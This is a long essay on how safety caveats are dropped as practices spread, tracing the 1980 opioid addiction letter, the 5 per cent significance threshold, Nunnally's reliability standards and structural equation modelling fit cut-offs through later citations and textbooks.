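# How safety caveats are lost as AI practices spread

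## Stated limits and how practices come to spread without them

People who devise a method, test or treatment usually publish caveats with it, such as which patients or data they tried it on, how sure they are of the result, and what nobody should use it for. Others who adopt the method often leave out the caveats, and people then use it in settings its makers never examined. Researchers have documented this pattern in medicine, statistics and finance. It also occurs in AI development, where companies and universities adopt one another's training techniques, tests and finished models.

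One of the best-measured cases involves a five-sentence letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, "Addiction Rare in Patients Treated with Narcotics" (Porter and Jick, 1980). Porter and Jick used the files of a Boston programme that monitored drugs in hospitals. Of 39,946 hospital patients, 11,882 had received at least one narcotic. They found four reasonably well documented cases of addiction among patients with no history of it, or about one for every 3,000 people who had received the drugs. They concluded that addiction is rare "in medical patients with no history of addiction".

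Thirty-seven years later, Leung, Macdonald and colleagues (2017) published *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction*, a citation audit of the letter. A citation audit compares later papers' accounts of a source with the source itself. They found 608 papers that cited the letter. Of these, 439 (72.2 per cent) used it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients on opioids, the class of drugs that Porter and Jick called narcotics, and 491 (80.8 per cent) did not mention that the letter's patients had been in hospital. So at least 322 papers, more than half, did both. Eleven other letters that the journal published around the same time had a median of 11 citations.

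The omission matters because a hospital patient may take opioids for a few days under supervision, while someone with chronic pain may take them at home for years. Leung and colleagues believe that the citations eased doctors' fears about long-term use and so contributed to the North American opioid crisis. Their citation counts cannot establish this because they do not show why doctors prescribed opioids. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale* describes much of the blame as supposition. Hershel Jick said in WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers Regrets* that none of his group's nearly 400 papers on drug safety had ever got into "such a bizarre and unhealthy situation".

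Some of the misreadings in the audit's appendix, which the Association of Health Care Journalists reprinted, are more instructive than the totals. A 1998 paper described a pain population with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction". It kept one of the letter's two limits, but replaced hospital patients with pain patients and changed a rare risk to no risk. A 1994 paper said the patients had cancer pain, which the letter does not support. A 2014 paper quoted the figures correctly, four cases in 11,882, but did not mention that the patients were in hospital. The first omission was in the letter's own heading, which mentions neither hospitals nor a history of addiction.

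### What counts as a caveat, and as losing one

Caveats come in four kinds.

- A scope condition names the population, task or setting in which a result or method holds. Porter and Jick stated two: the patients were in hospital, and they had no history of addiction.
- A statement of uncertainty tells the reader how far to trust the result, for instance by giving a margin of error or admitting that the evidence is thin.
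- A warning against a use rules out an application by name, as when the makers of a screening questionnaire write that nobody should diagnose a patient from it alone.
- A precondition is something the user must do first. *The core of the matter* (2022), a study of scientists who look for microbes in rock from beneath the seafloor, supplies an example: someone has to test each drilled core for contamination before a microbiologist can rely on it.

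People lose different kinds of caveats in different ways. A scope condition may be a single word, which an author can delete while tidying a sentence. Meeting a precondition takes time and money, so adopters are tempted to keep the wording and skip the work. A caveat can therefore be lost in a text or in use. In either case, it still holds but is absent from a later version of the practice.

Applying the "still holds" part of that definition takes judgement. If Porter and Jick had followed patients at home for several years, found the same low rate, and published it, later authors could have dropped the word "hospitalized" with good reason. That would be revision, which means openly changing or withdrawing a caveat and giving a reason, and it is how a method ought to improve.

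Omitting common knowledge is a harder case. *Laboratory Life* (Latour and Woolgar, 1979), an anthropological study of a hormone laboratory, describes a scientist who based an argument on how rats behave in "the grid test". A colleague from another field had to ask what that was, and the scientist, somewhat taken aback, explained that an untreated rat climbs down a vertical wire mesh, while a rat on a neuroleptic drug stays where it is. Specialists would not have needed the explanation, but when a text omits such knowledge, readers who cannot supply it themselves lose information. A pharmacologist in the early 1980s may well have known that the Boston programme covered hospital patients, but a family doctor reading a review article fifteen years later probably did not.

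Other limits were never stated. Porter and Jick's letter gave no information about dose, methods or how long the patients took the drugs. An author who applied its finding to long-term treatment went well beyond the evidence, but did not omit a stated limit on duration, because the letter contained none.

### Three ideas from sociology

Latour and Woolgar sorted the statements they found in the laboratory's papers and conversations into five types. Type 1 is a conjecture. Type 2 is a claim accompanied by remarks about how good the evidence is. Type 3 attributes the claim to someone, as in "the structure of GH.RH was reported to be X", where GH.RH is a hormone. Without the attribution, it becomes type 4, "the structure of GH.RH is X", the usual style of a textbook. Type 5 is a claim so familiar that nobody states it. Latour and Woolgar call the qualifying phrases modalities, and on their account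 a scientist's whole aim is to persuade colleagues to drop them. They followed one of the laboratory's papers through 62 later citations. In 31 of these, the citing paper used the conclusion as a fact in its introduction. Four papers confirmed the conclusion with new data, and one raised a doubt.

On this view, qualifiers disappear in the ordinary course of science, often justifiably, because confirming evidence has come in. Latour and Woolgar also noted that a reference attached to a claim may weaken it, by reminding readers that a particular person made it, or may be the only thing that gives it any weight. Counting hedging words is therefore a poor way to measure loss. Their scheme also suits uncertainty better than scope. "Was reported to be" comments on the evidence for a claim, whereas "in hospital patients" is part of the claim, and an author who deletes it asserts something different.

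Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist who studied the guidance of nuclear missiles, argued in *The Certainty Trough* (1998) that people who use or sponsor a technology without having built it are less uncertain about it than either its makers or outsiders and critics. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the making of the technology, these users and sponsors sit at the low point in the middle. *Does "distance lend enchantment"?* (Denia and Durant, 2025) summarises the missile case: developers of guidance systems and experts who favoured rival approaches both saw more uncertainty in the accuracy figures than did the prospective customers, who in MacKenzie's phrase "believe what the brochures tell them".

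Two remarks from the 66 interviews behind *The core of the matter* fit the curve. One professor recalled that the crew had put a dye in the drilling fluid. The professor was "not sure of the exact details" but took the negative result to mean that "we can be sure we have no contamination". Another, who had developed such checks and published critical reviews of them, called a new detection method "completely bogus". The two may not have been talking about the same test, so their remarks are only an illustration.

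*Seductive Simulations?* (Lahsen 2005) seriously challenges MacKenzie's trough. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists around them. The models were produced at several sites, which made it hard to tell makers from users, and the modellers were sometimes worse than certain users at spotting a model's faults. If Lahsen is right, a method's published caveats may be incomplete from the start, and an adopter who copied every one of them could still be overconfident. Denia and Durant's own study is weaker evidence against the trough. In three focus groups, people who had just taken a class on making deepfakes (fake but realistic videos) were more positive about the technology than museum visitors or shoppers. But nobody seriously questioned whether deepfakes work, so the groups differed in how much they liked the technology, not in the certainty that MacKenzie's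 trough describes.

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, examined what organisations do with a practice after adopting it. They argued that schools, hospitals and firms take on the procedures society regards as proper, because this brings legitimacy and resources whether or not the procedures work. The procedures then conflict with daily work. Checking closely would only create a public record of failures, so organisations keep their official procedures separate from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Goals become vague, inspection becomes ceremonial, and people inside and outside the organisation assume that everyone is acting in good faith. In one of their examples, hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates.

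Preconditions are the caveats most exposed to decoupling. An organisation can adopt a test and display the certificate without ever doing the checks that the test's makers required, even though the manual still contains all their instructions. Meyer and Rowan did not regard this confidence in unchecked work as fraud, and they took no position on whether decoupling does harm on balance. Their paper is theoretical, offering propositions and suggesting ways to test them, so it gives a reason to look for this kind of loss but does not estimate how common it is.

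### Compression, distance and incentive

There are three rival explanations for why a caveat goes missing: the shorter text had no room for it (compression), the adopter never knew of it (distance), or the adopter knew of it and gained by leaving it out (incentive). Each calls for a different remedy, so it is useful to know what evidence would distinguish them.

If compression explains the losses, shorter texts should omit more details, and favourable details should disappear about as often as unfavourable ones. The heading of the 1980 letter fits this explanation. The 491 papers mostly do not, since a journal article has room for the word "hospitalized". Compression could still explain those omissions if the limit is the writer's attention to a passing reference, not space on the page. An auditor could test this by checking whether writers who discussed the letter at length mentioned the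 hospital setting much more often than those who gave it half a sentence.

If caveats are lost because writers are far removed from the original source, people who read the original should keep the caveat, losses should increase each time the practice is passed on, and authors should repeat one another's mistakes. Some errors should also make the method look worse than it is. The 1994 paper with the cancer patients looks like a case of distance, because someone who had read the five-sentence original would be unlikely to think it was about cancer, which it never mentions.

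Signs that incentives caused the loss of caveats are that the losses all favour the adopter, cluster among those who profit, and occur where the adopter demonstrably had access to the caveat. Gupta, Chernesky and colleagues (2024), in *The opioid industry's use of scientific evidence to advance claims*, searched an archive of millions of documents that opioid companies and their consultants had to disclose in lawsuits. They found 3,666 documents that cited 15 scientific articles in support of five common but inaccurate claims. One was a template letter for the sales force of Purdue, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, to use with doctors who worried about addiction. The template cites Porter and Jick's 1980 letter and misstates how long their patients had taken opioids. Citations of the 1980 letter had more than doubled in 1996, when OxyContin came on the market. In 2007 the manufacturer and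 three executives pleaded guilty to misleading regulators, doctors and patients about the risk of addiction.

This is strong evidence of motive, but it doesn't quite show that whoever drafted the template knew what the 1980 letter contained. Showing that would take something like an earlier draft with the correct wording or an email about the change. Gupta and colleagues also found the industry's claims in the publications of groups with no product to sell. A network of clinicians who treat homeless people advised its members to rule out "pseudoaddiction", the idea that a patient who seems addicted may only have undertreated pain, before diagnosing a substance use disorder. It cited a report on a single patient. Gupta and colleagues allow that the network may not have known how weak this support was. An incentive at one handover can therefore produce distance at the next, so the three explanations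 have to be tested separately at each step.

They may not cover everything, either. Becker and Fiellin (2017), in a *BMJ* editorial on the audit, pointed to faulty reasoning and cognitive bias. A writer may have read the letter and gained nothing from misreporting it, but overlooked the word "hospitalized" because the conclusion was welcome. Meyer and Rowan's organisations are also hard to classify, since they gain respectability from a practice and would rather not look into it. One test is whether an adopter turns down easy chances to learn the limits, which someone who was merely uninformed would have no reason to do. The clearest evidence would come from an experiment that gave some adopters more space, gave others the original text, and penalised a third group for omissions, then compared how many caveats each group kept.

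### Measuring loss

The citation audit is the most established method. The auditor collects every paper that cites a source and compares each citation with the source's actual wording to classify it. Leung and colleagues had two reviewers independently classify every citation, using categories adapted from an existing taxonomy of citation behaviour, and counted citations of neighbouring letters for comparison. In *Pseudoaddiction*, Greene and Chambers (2015) applied a similar procedure to a concept, searching Medline for every article containing the term "pseudoaddiction". Of the 224 articles that had appeared by 2014, only 18 contributed to the idea or questioned it, from anecdote or theory, and none tested it empirically. Other auditors have examined the citations given for numerical cut-offs used by psychologists and management researchers.

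An audit misses the papers in which the caveat is most completely lost. Once a claim is so taken for granted that Latour and Woolgar would class it as type 5, authors stop citing anything for it, so their papers never enter the sample.

Comparing successive texts avoids this problem by starting from the documents. The researcher lines up two editions of a policy, or a paper with its press release and the resulting news story, and marks each caveat as kept, weakened, changed or gone. Because the texts are in order, the researcher can see at which step a caveat disappeared and look there for a stated reason, which distinguishes revision from loss. The method does not show why an unexplained deletion happened, and it depends on having the intermediate versions. If a draft is missing, the researcher may blame the wrong person.

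Where copies carry a record of their origin, a researcher can trace each one to its parent and check whether it kept the parent's caveats. People who share AI models online often record which earlier model they modified, and researchers have used those records to follow licences and documentation across generations of copies. This method is particularly suited to testing the distance explanation, because researchers can count the caveats lost at each generation from the original. Medical claims rarely have such records. An author who took the 1980 letter's conclusion from a review article could cite Porter and Jick directly, and readers could not tell from the reference list that the claim came from the review.

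All three methods examine documents, so an organisation that keeps a precondition in its manual but skips the work it requires would pass all of them. Someone would have to watch the staff at work or interview them to catch this, and Meyer and Rowan's theory predicts that the organisations with the most to hide will minimise inspection.

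## The 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance

Researchers in psychology, medicine and many other fields call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. To calculate a p-value, a researcher assumes that a null hypothesis is true, usually that a treatment makes no difference. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of getting data at least as extreme as the observed data.

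In *Statistical Rituals*, the psychologist Gigerenzer (2018) gives the example of a die that may be fair or loaded. Someone throws it twice and gets two sixes. A fair die has a 1 in 36 chance of doing this, so the p-value is about 0.03 and the result is significant at the 5 per cent level. This does not mean that the die has a 97 per cent chance of being loaded. That chance depends partly on how common loaded dice are, which the calculation does not include. The result also does not mean that 97 per cent of further tries would give double sixes.

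### What Fisher, Neyman and Pearson wrote

The 5 per cent level comes from the British statistician Ronald Fisher. In a 1925 passage quoted in the tutorial *Null hypothesis significance testing*, Fisher noted that a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a deviation of nearly two standard deviations (a measure of spread) and that this was a "convenient" place to draw the line. A year later, Fisher added that a finding counts as established only when scientists can design an experiment that "rarely fails to give this level of significance". The 2023 post *on the past and future of null hypothesis significance testing*, on a Columbia University statistics blog, explains why so lenient a level made sense for crop trials, where the test was a screen for results worth repeating. Missing a useful innovation did more harm than a false alarm, because other growers would soon try the innovation and find that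 it failed.

Fisher (1929), in *The Statistical Method in Psychical Research*, made the same point to people investigating telepathy and similar phenomena. He called 5 per cent "an arbitrary, but convenient, level of significance" and wrote that isolated significant results that the experimenter cannot reproduce are "left in suspense pending further investigation".

Fisher was not consistent about this. In *The Design of Experiments* (1935), his most influential book among social scientists, he described 5 per cent as the usual standard and said that experimenters are prepared to ignore results that fall short of it. *Mindless statistics* (Gigerenzer, 2004) traces part of the later convention to that sentence. By 1956 Fisher had openly changed his position and rejected fixed levels altogether. He wrote that no "scientific worker has a fixed level of significance" for use every year and in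 all circumstances, and that a good one considers each case in the light of the evidence. Textbook authors in the 1940s could not have known of this later warning, but his conditions of 1926 and 1929 were already in print.

The Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman and the British statistician Egon Pearson wanted tests to serve a different purpose, as rules of behaviour that keep mistakes rare over many uses. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), they argued that no test based on probability can by itself provide "any valuable evidence of the truth or falsehood" of a particular hypothesis. To construct such a rule, the researcher has to state at least one alternative to the null hypothesis, because there are two mistakes to control: rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and accepting it when the alternative is true. The test's power is its chance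 of avoiding the second mistake. A test with 80 per cent power will detect the effect named in the alternative four times out of five, if that effect is real.

Neyman and Pearson wrote that the balance between the two kinds of mistake "must be left to the investigator". They compared the choice to deciding how many judges' votes should be needed to convict a prisoner, which depends on whether the punishment is death or a fine and on how dangerous released criminals are. Amrhein and colleagues (2017), in *The earth is flat (p > 0.05)*, point out that Neyman and Pearson never recommended a fixed threshold.

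In Gigerenzer's example of the method, a firm makes metal plates for medical instruments. The plates should average 8 millimetres across, and an average of 10 would endanger patients. Because shipping dangerous plates could be a disaster and stopping production needlessly is a nuisance, the manufacturer accepts a false alarm on one good day in ten to keep the chance of missing a bad batch down to one in a thousand. She then works out how many plates to measure each day. When the alarm goes off, she stops the line without necessarily believing that anything is wrong.

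Fisher thought that this kind of reasoning belonged in factories, not in science, and called Neyman's position "childish". Neyman replied that some of Fisher's tests were "worse than useless". Neither side wanted inference to be mechanical, and each accused the other of wanting to make it so.

### Psychology textbooks and the null ritual

Before 1940, few articles in psychology reported a significance test. In 1955 and 1956, more than 80 per cent of the articles in four leading journals did, and almost all of those reported a significant effect. Psychologists mostly learned the method from textbooks by other psychologists. J. P. Guilford's *Fundamental Statistics in Psychology and Education* (1942) was probably the most widely read.

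What the textbooks taught, according to Gigerenzer, was a procedure that no statistician had proposed. He calls it the null ritual.

1. Set up a null hypothesis of no difference or no correlation, without saying what your own hypothesis predicts.
2. Reject the null hypothesis at the 5 per cent level and, if the result is significant, accept your own hypothesis.
3. Always do this.

Each step removes a decision that at least one of the original theories left to the researcher. The first removes the choice of hypotheses. Fisher's null hypothesis could be anything the researcher wanted to test, such as a correlation of 0.5, and Neyman and Pearson also required a stated alternative. In the second step, the researcher no longer weighs one kind of mistake against the other or considers power. In the third, the researcher no longer asks whether the test suits the problem. In later work, Fisher recommended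 it only where researchers knew very little.

Textbook authors also removed the names of the people behind the procedure. They usually presented it as statistics itself, without saying that its parts came from rival theories. The index of the 1965 edition of Guilford's book lists about 100 authors, but not Neyman or Pearson. Latour and Woolgar observed the same step in the laboratory they studied, where a claim with an author became a plain fact. Readers who had never heard of Neyman and Pearson could hardly look up the limits they had set.

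*The Null Ritual* (Gigerenzer, Krauss and Vitouch, 2004) provides some evidence of why authors wrote this way. It reports that Hays, the author of a widely read textbook, dropped a chapter on Bayesian statistics, which does calculate the probability of a hypothesis. Hays told Gigerenzer that the publisher had wanted a cookbook with no hint of alternative methods. The publisher seems to have given Hays an incentive to leave out alternatives at the point where the method passed from statisticians to students. But this is one author's explanation of an embarrassing decision, and we have it only from a critic of the resulting books.

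Journal incentives had the same effect. A. W. Melton, who edited the *Journal of Experimental Psychology*, made significance tests a condition of publication. In its 1974 manual, the American Psychological Association warned authors not to read anything into results that narrowly missed the usual significance levels, and told them to "treat the result section like an income tax return." The association deleted the passage in 1983.

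But incentives do not explain everything. When Geoffrey Loftus took over the journal *Memory & Cognition* in 1993, he asked authors to send graphs and averages instead of routine p-values. Many insisted on p-values anyway, and Loftus told Gigerenzer that these authors were deeply anxious about giving them up. Gigerenzer concludes that researchers sincerely believe in the ritual. This case alone would be weak evidence for that, since an author whose paper Loftus rejected would need p-values for the next journal.

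Surveys give the idea better support. Haller and Krauss gave German psychologists and students six false statements about what a p-value of 0.01 means, and told them that all six might be false. All 44 students accepted at least one, as did 90 per cent of the 39 lecturers and professors who did not teach statistics and 80 per cent of the 30 people who did. Gigerenzer pooled several surveys and found that 39 per cent of academic psychologists outside statistics, and 20 per cent of those who taught it, believed that a p-value gives the chance of a successful replication. The response rate was about 10 per cent in one of the larger surveys and 7 per cent in another. Every statement on Haller and Krauss's list overstates what a p-value can tell you, so their survey could not have found people who understate it.

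Falk and Greenbaum tested their Israeli students after having them read a well-known article warning against these mistakes. Only 13 per cent chose the correct answer, "None of the statements is correct". This makes it harder to believe that people make the mistakes simply because they never heard the caveats.

### Was it ever a hybrid?

Gigerenzer describes the null ritual as an incoherent mixture of Fisher's methods with Neyman and Pearson's. Schimmack (2025), in *The Mythical Marriage of Fisher and Neyman-Pearson*, replies that psychologists' practice was never a mixture: "It's pure Fisher." Fixed levels such as 0.05 and 0.01 came from Fisher's printed tables, which researchers needed before they had computers. Textbooks mentioned Type II errors, in which a test misses a real effect, but did not tie them to a specific alternative hypothesis, and hardly anyone calculated their probability.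 Researchers published results below 0.05 and forgot the rest. Schimmack's blog post, which grew out of a long discussion with ChatGPT, offers no new survey of textbooks or articles.

The evidence on power supports Schimmack. In 1962 Jacob Cohen found that studies in a major psychology journal had, on average, about an even chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. When Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer checked the same journal 24 years later, 2 of 64 researchers mentioned power and none had estimated it. Gigerenzer and colleagues later found that researchers had calculated power for nine of some 220 articles from 2000 to 2002. People who had adopted half of Neyman and Pearson's theory would presumably have calculated power more often.

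A reader of Schimmack's post objected that students do learn to state an alternative hypothesis, which Fisher's method lacks, although it is usually just that there is some difference. The strict yes-or-no decision also supports Gigerenzer's view. Schimmack granted that crediting this decision to Neyman and Pearson was "partially true", but insisted that the cut-offs themselves were Fisher's.

What psychologists lost depends on which history is right. If they never took up Neyman and Pearson's method, they adopted a different method with weaker requirements rather than dropping requirements they had once accepted. But "pure Fisher" cannot be right either, unless it refers only to his sentence from 1935. In 1926 and 1929 Fisher wanted an experiment that would succeed repeatedly, and on either history psychologists lost that condition. They rarely checked whether results could be repeated.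 An analysis of 362 psychology articles in 1959 found no replications, and one in 2012 put replications at about 1 per cent of original articles.

### The definition in introductory textbooks

In *Failing Grade*, Cassidy, Dimova and colleagues (2019) examined how 30 introductory psychology textbooks explained statistical significance. The sample included the best-sellers in the United States and Canada for 2017 and 2018. Three of the researchers independently coded each book against a list of known errors, then met to settle their disagreements. Where a book defined significance in several places, they used the definition a reader was most likely to see, preferring the main text to a sidebar and a sidebar to an appendix or glossary. They coded longer explanations separately.

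Of the 30 books, 28 defined or explained statistical significance, and 25 of those contained at least one error, which is the 89 per cent in the paper's subtitle. The most common error by far was saying that a significant result has less than a 5 per cent probability of being due to chance. It appeared in 20 of 25 definitions and 24 of 28 explanations.

The mistake is easy to make. The correct definition describes how often data like these would turn up if chance alone were at work. If an author drops that condition to shorten the sentence, what remains sounds like the probability that chance was at work. Cassidy and colleagues thought that many of the passages needed little more than a statement that the test begins by assuming the null hypothesis, and the removal of anything that contradicted this. Compression may therefore explain part of the problem, but an introductory textbook has room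 for one more clause. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that authors may have drawn on similar sources, or may have found this particular mistake tempting when writing for beginners, but their study cannot show which. The mistake goes back at least to 1942, when Guilford told readers of his book that a test could show a hypothesis to be "probably correct" or "probably wrong".

*Failing grade, or a C+?* (Pegler, 2019) offered a "tentative defense" of the textbooks. Beginners find the technical definition hard, so the textbook authors may have chosen a rough version on purpose, hoping students would learn a better one later. Pegler suggested asking them, to find out whether they had misunderstood the method or deliberately simplified it.

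The philosopher of statistics Mayo (2016), in *A small p-value indicates it's improbable...*, makes a more ambitious defence, arguing that people who call a significant result unlikely to be due to chance usually mean that chance alone would rarely produce such results, which is true. One commenter replied that this is not how English works. Someone who asks how probable it is that their symptoms are due to heart disease wants to know whether they have heart disease, not how probable such symptoms are in people who have it.

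The commenter's reading is the more natural one, but the more important weakness in Mayo's argument is its assumption that the researcher "follows Fisher" and has a pattern of significant results from several experiments. She concedes that people who use significance tests often have no such pattern. The textbooks define the significance of a single result, so their definitions need the condition that was lost.

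### What a 5 per cent level means in practice

Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. With 80 per cent power, they detect 80 of the true ones. At the 5 per cent threshold, 45 of the 900 false hypotheses also give a significant result. So 45 of the 125 significant results, or 36 per cent, are false. A student who had learned the textbook definition would expect no more than 5 per cent.

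The table repeats the calculation under other conditions, always with 100 true hypotheses in 1,000.

| Condition | Real effects found | False positives | Share of significant results that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent level, 80 per cent power | 80 | 45 | 36% |
| 5 per cent level, 50 per cent power | 50 | 45 | 47% |
| 5 per cent level, 80 per cent power, significant in two independent experiments | 64 | 2.25 | 3% |
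| 0.5 per cent level, 80 per cent power | 80 | 4.5 | 5% |

The second row uses roughly the power that Cohen found in 1962. Lower power does not produce more false positives, but it detects fewer real effects, so nearly half of the significant results are now false. The third row applies Fisher's condition in its mildest form, a single successful repetition, and the false share falls from 36 per cent to 3. The repetition also misses 16 real effects that the first test detected.

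The share of significant results that are false depends on how many of the hypotheses were true. If half were true, only about 6 per cent of significant results would be false at 80 per cent power, and the textbook definition would do little harm. Researchers rarely know this proportion. The arithmetic also assumes that they run one test per hypothesis and report every result. Researchers who try several analyses and publish the one that reached significance will produce more than 45 false positives.

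Real replication rates can be much lower than the first row implies. If researchers repeated all 125 of those experiments with the same power, about 66, or 53 per cent, would be significant again. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to replicate 53 landmark articles and succeeded with six. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the large gap suggests that low power, selective reporting or unlikely hypotheses caused many of the failures, and that the 5 per cent level was only partly responsible.

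### The 2016 statement and the dispute that followed

In 2016 the American Statistical Association published six principles on p-values. It said that p-values can be useful but that people commonly misuse and misinterpret them. The second principle is that a p-value does not measure the probability that a hypothesis is true, or the probability that chance alone produced the data. Mayo accepts the first part of this principle but disputes the second. The statement was an attempt to restore old caveats, and Ronald Wasserstein and Nicole Lazar, who introduced it, wrote that nothing in it was new.

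Statisticians then disagreed about whether caveats would be enough. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) lists the main proposals. Benjamin and colleagues wanted a stricter threshold, and the 2026 paper compares 0.05 with 0.005. Others wanted to report p-values as a continuous measure with no threshold, to replace them with confidence intervals (ranges of effect sizes compatible with the data), or to decide each case by its costs and benefits. In 2019 Wasserstein, Lazar and Schirm introduced a special issue under the title "Moving to a World Beyond p < 0.05". Two years later, a task force that the association's president had appointed answered that p-values and significance tests remain valid tools if people apply and interpret them properly.

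The last row of the table shows that a stricter level cuts the false share from 36 per cent to 5. But keeping power at 80 per cent would require larger samples, and a researcher who could not collect them would miss more real effects. Neyman and Pearson left the investigator to balance these two mistakes. A universal level of 0.005 would fix that balance for everyone in advance, as 0.05 did. Abolishing the threshold would return the decision to researchers, though the surveys give little reason to think that most of them are ready for it.

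There is little evidence on whether any of this has changed what researchers do. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of the decade since the statement, concludes that practice "has changed less than guidance". It cites a search of biomedical abstracts and articles from 1990 to 2015, which found that authors increasingly reported p-values, and that 96 per cent of the abstracts with p-values had at least one at or below 0.05. The search is a useful baseline, but it ends before the statement appeared. In an earlier attempt at reform, the American Psychological Association recommended alternatives in its 2001 manual, but a follow-up study found little change in what researchers did.

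Schimmack is more hopeful and says that psychologists are now replacing Fisher's test with confidence intervals, but gives no count. Even a count could mislead, because a 95 per cent confidence interval that excludes zero normally corresponds to a p-value below 0.05. A researcher who checks only whether the interval includes zero is still using the 5 per cent threshold.

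## Cut-offs for reliability and model fit in psychology and management research

Psychologists and management researchers also apply cut-offs, numbers above or below which they treat a result as acceptable, to their questionnaires and statistical models. They often do this before they run a significance test. In *The Sources of Four Commonly Reported Cutoff Criteria*, Lance, Butts and Michels (2006) traced four cut-offs to the works that researchers usually cite for them. For three of the four, they audited the citations in papers published from 2000 to 2004 in 11 journals, mostly in management and organisational psychology. Unlike the auditors of the 1980 opioid letter, they do not report having two people classify each citation independently.

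### Nunnally's three standards of reliability

The reliability of a questionnaire or test is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people. At a reliability of 0.70, 30 per cent of the variation is measurement error. Researchers usually estimate reliability with coefficient alpha, also called Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people answer the questions on a scale consistently and when the scale has more questions.

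Many papers call a scale acceptable because its reliability exceeds 0.70, and cite the 1978 edition of Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory*. Nunnally wrote that a satisfactory level "depends on how a measure is being used", and gave separate levels for three uses. In the early stages of research, where rough instruments save time and energy, 0.70 was enough. For basic research he considered 0.80 adequate. Where an important decision depends on one person's exact score, he found it "frightening to think that any measurement error is permitted", and set 0.90 as the minimum and 0.95 as the desirable standard.

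Lance and colleagues found 90 citations of the book, 40 of them for the 0.70 standard. Only four of the 40 concerned early research or the development of a new scale, for which Nunnally had allowed 0.70. Another 26 applied the number to ordinary basic or applied research, and two mentioned it in the abstract as a convention. The remaining eight cited the standard and then reported results from scales that fell short of it.

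Nunnally changed only one of his three reliability standards. In the 1967 edition he accepted "0.60 or 0.50" in early research, and in the 1978 edition he raised this to 0.70. In all three editions, including the 1994 one with Ira Bernstein, he asked for 0.80 in basic research and at least 0.90 for decisions about individuals. Researchers, not Nunnally, took the one standard he had revised and applied it to work for which he had consistently asked for more.

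### What the lower standard costs

Two formulas show why the intended use matters. The first gives the standard error of measurement, which is the typical size of the error in one person's score:

standard error = standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

The second gives the correlation that a researcher can expect to observe between two imperfect measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first × reliability of the second)

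Suppose two applicants take a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, and one is really 10 points better than the other. The third column of the table shows how often the test would put them in the wrong order if errors are normally distributed. The last two columns concern a researcher studying two traits whose true correlation is 0.50, using equally reliable measures. The sample sizes are approximate and give 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent significance level.

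| Reliability | Standard error, in standard deviations | Applicants in the wrong order | Observed correlation | People needed to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.55 | 19% | 0.35 | 62 |
| 0.80 | 0.45 | 15% | 0.40 | 47 |
| 0.90 | 0.32 | 7% | 0.45 | 37 |
| 0.95 | 0.22 | 2% | 0.48 | 33 |

An employer who hired using a test with a reliability of 0.70 would choose the worse of these two applicants almost one time in five. Lance and colleagues say much better tests are needed for decisions such as college admission, professional licensing and placing older people in institutional care.

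But most of the papers in the audit reported research and involved no such decisions. The researchers mainly risked missing real effects, because a correlation of 0.35 is harder to detect than one of 0.50. That harm is milder than the false reassurance about opioids, and much of it falls on the researchers. Unreliable measures can also produce false findings. If a researcher uses an unreliable questionnaire to control for anxiety, part of anxiety's influence remains in the data, and the researcher may attribute it to something else.

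Researchers may also have met Nunnally's higher standard without citing it. *Meta-Analysis of Coefficient Alpha* (Greco, O'Boyle and colleagues, 2018) pooled alphas for 36 commonly used measures of personality, attitudes and behaviour, from 1,675 samples with nearly a million people in total. The alphas almost always exceeded 0.70 and were generally above 0.80, so the missing limit probably did little damage for well-established scales. New or home-made scales are more likely to fall between 0.70 and 0.80, and a study of 36 popular measures provides little evidence about them.

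Published alphas may also overstate how reliable scales are. In *An Aberrant Abundance of Cronbach's Alpha Values at .70*, Hussey, Alsalti and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 30,000 alphas from American Psychological Association journals, more than 89,000 from industrial and organisational psychology journals, and more than 67,000 from a database of psychological tests. They looked for surpluses of values at 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, and found robust evidence of one at 0.70 that legitimate ways of building a scale could not explain. Such a surplus can arise when researchers drop questions until the alpha in their own sample reaches the cut-off, which Hussey and colleagues call α-hacking, or when journals reject papers whose scales fall just short.

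The clearest surplus of reported reliability values is at 0.70, although it would probably be at 0.80 if researchers had been following Nunnally's standard for basic research. This suggests that authors and editors enforce the 0.70 cut-off without the limit he placed on it.

It is harder to say why the limit disappeared. The mistake benefits the people who make it, since 0.70 is easier to reach than 0.80, which suggests that incentive played a part. But Lance and colleagues suspect that many authors copied the reference from earlier papers without opening the book, in which case they would never have seen the higher figures. Copying is a somewhat better explanation for the eight papers whose own scales missed the standard they cited, since their authors gained little by citing it. Compression is a poor explanation, because "0.80 for basic research" takes up hardly more room than "0.70".

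### From "can be improved" to "good fit"

The next cut-off, whose meaning was reversed, is used in structural equation modelling. In this method, a researcher proposes a network of causes and effects, for example that fair treatment by a manager increases trust and that trust makes people less likely to resign. Software calculates the correlations that this network implies and compares them with those in the data. A fit index summarises how well they match.

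Peter Bentler and Douglas Bonett proposed one such index, the normed fit index, in 1980. It compares the researcher's model with a baseline model in which none of the variables are related:

normed fit index = (misfit of baseline − misfit of model) ÷ misfit of baseline

If the baseline has a misfit of 1,000 and the researcher's model has a misfit of 100, the index is 0.90. The same model misfit would give 0.80 with a baseline misfit of 500, and 0.95 with a baseline misfit of 2,000. A high value therefore depends partly on how badly the baseline fits, and a model can reach 0.90 even if it omits an important relationship.

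Bentler and Bonett said little about which values were good enough. They wrote that researchers would need experience to find out, and that in their own experience models below 0.90 "can usually be improved substantially". They were referring only to their own index and the older Tucker-Lewis index. Their remark does not imply that a model above 0.90 is good, just as "students who score below 40 usually need more teaching" does not imply that everyone above 40 has mastered the subject.

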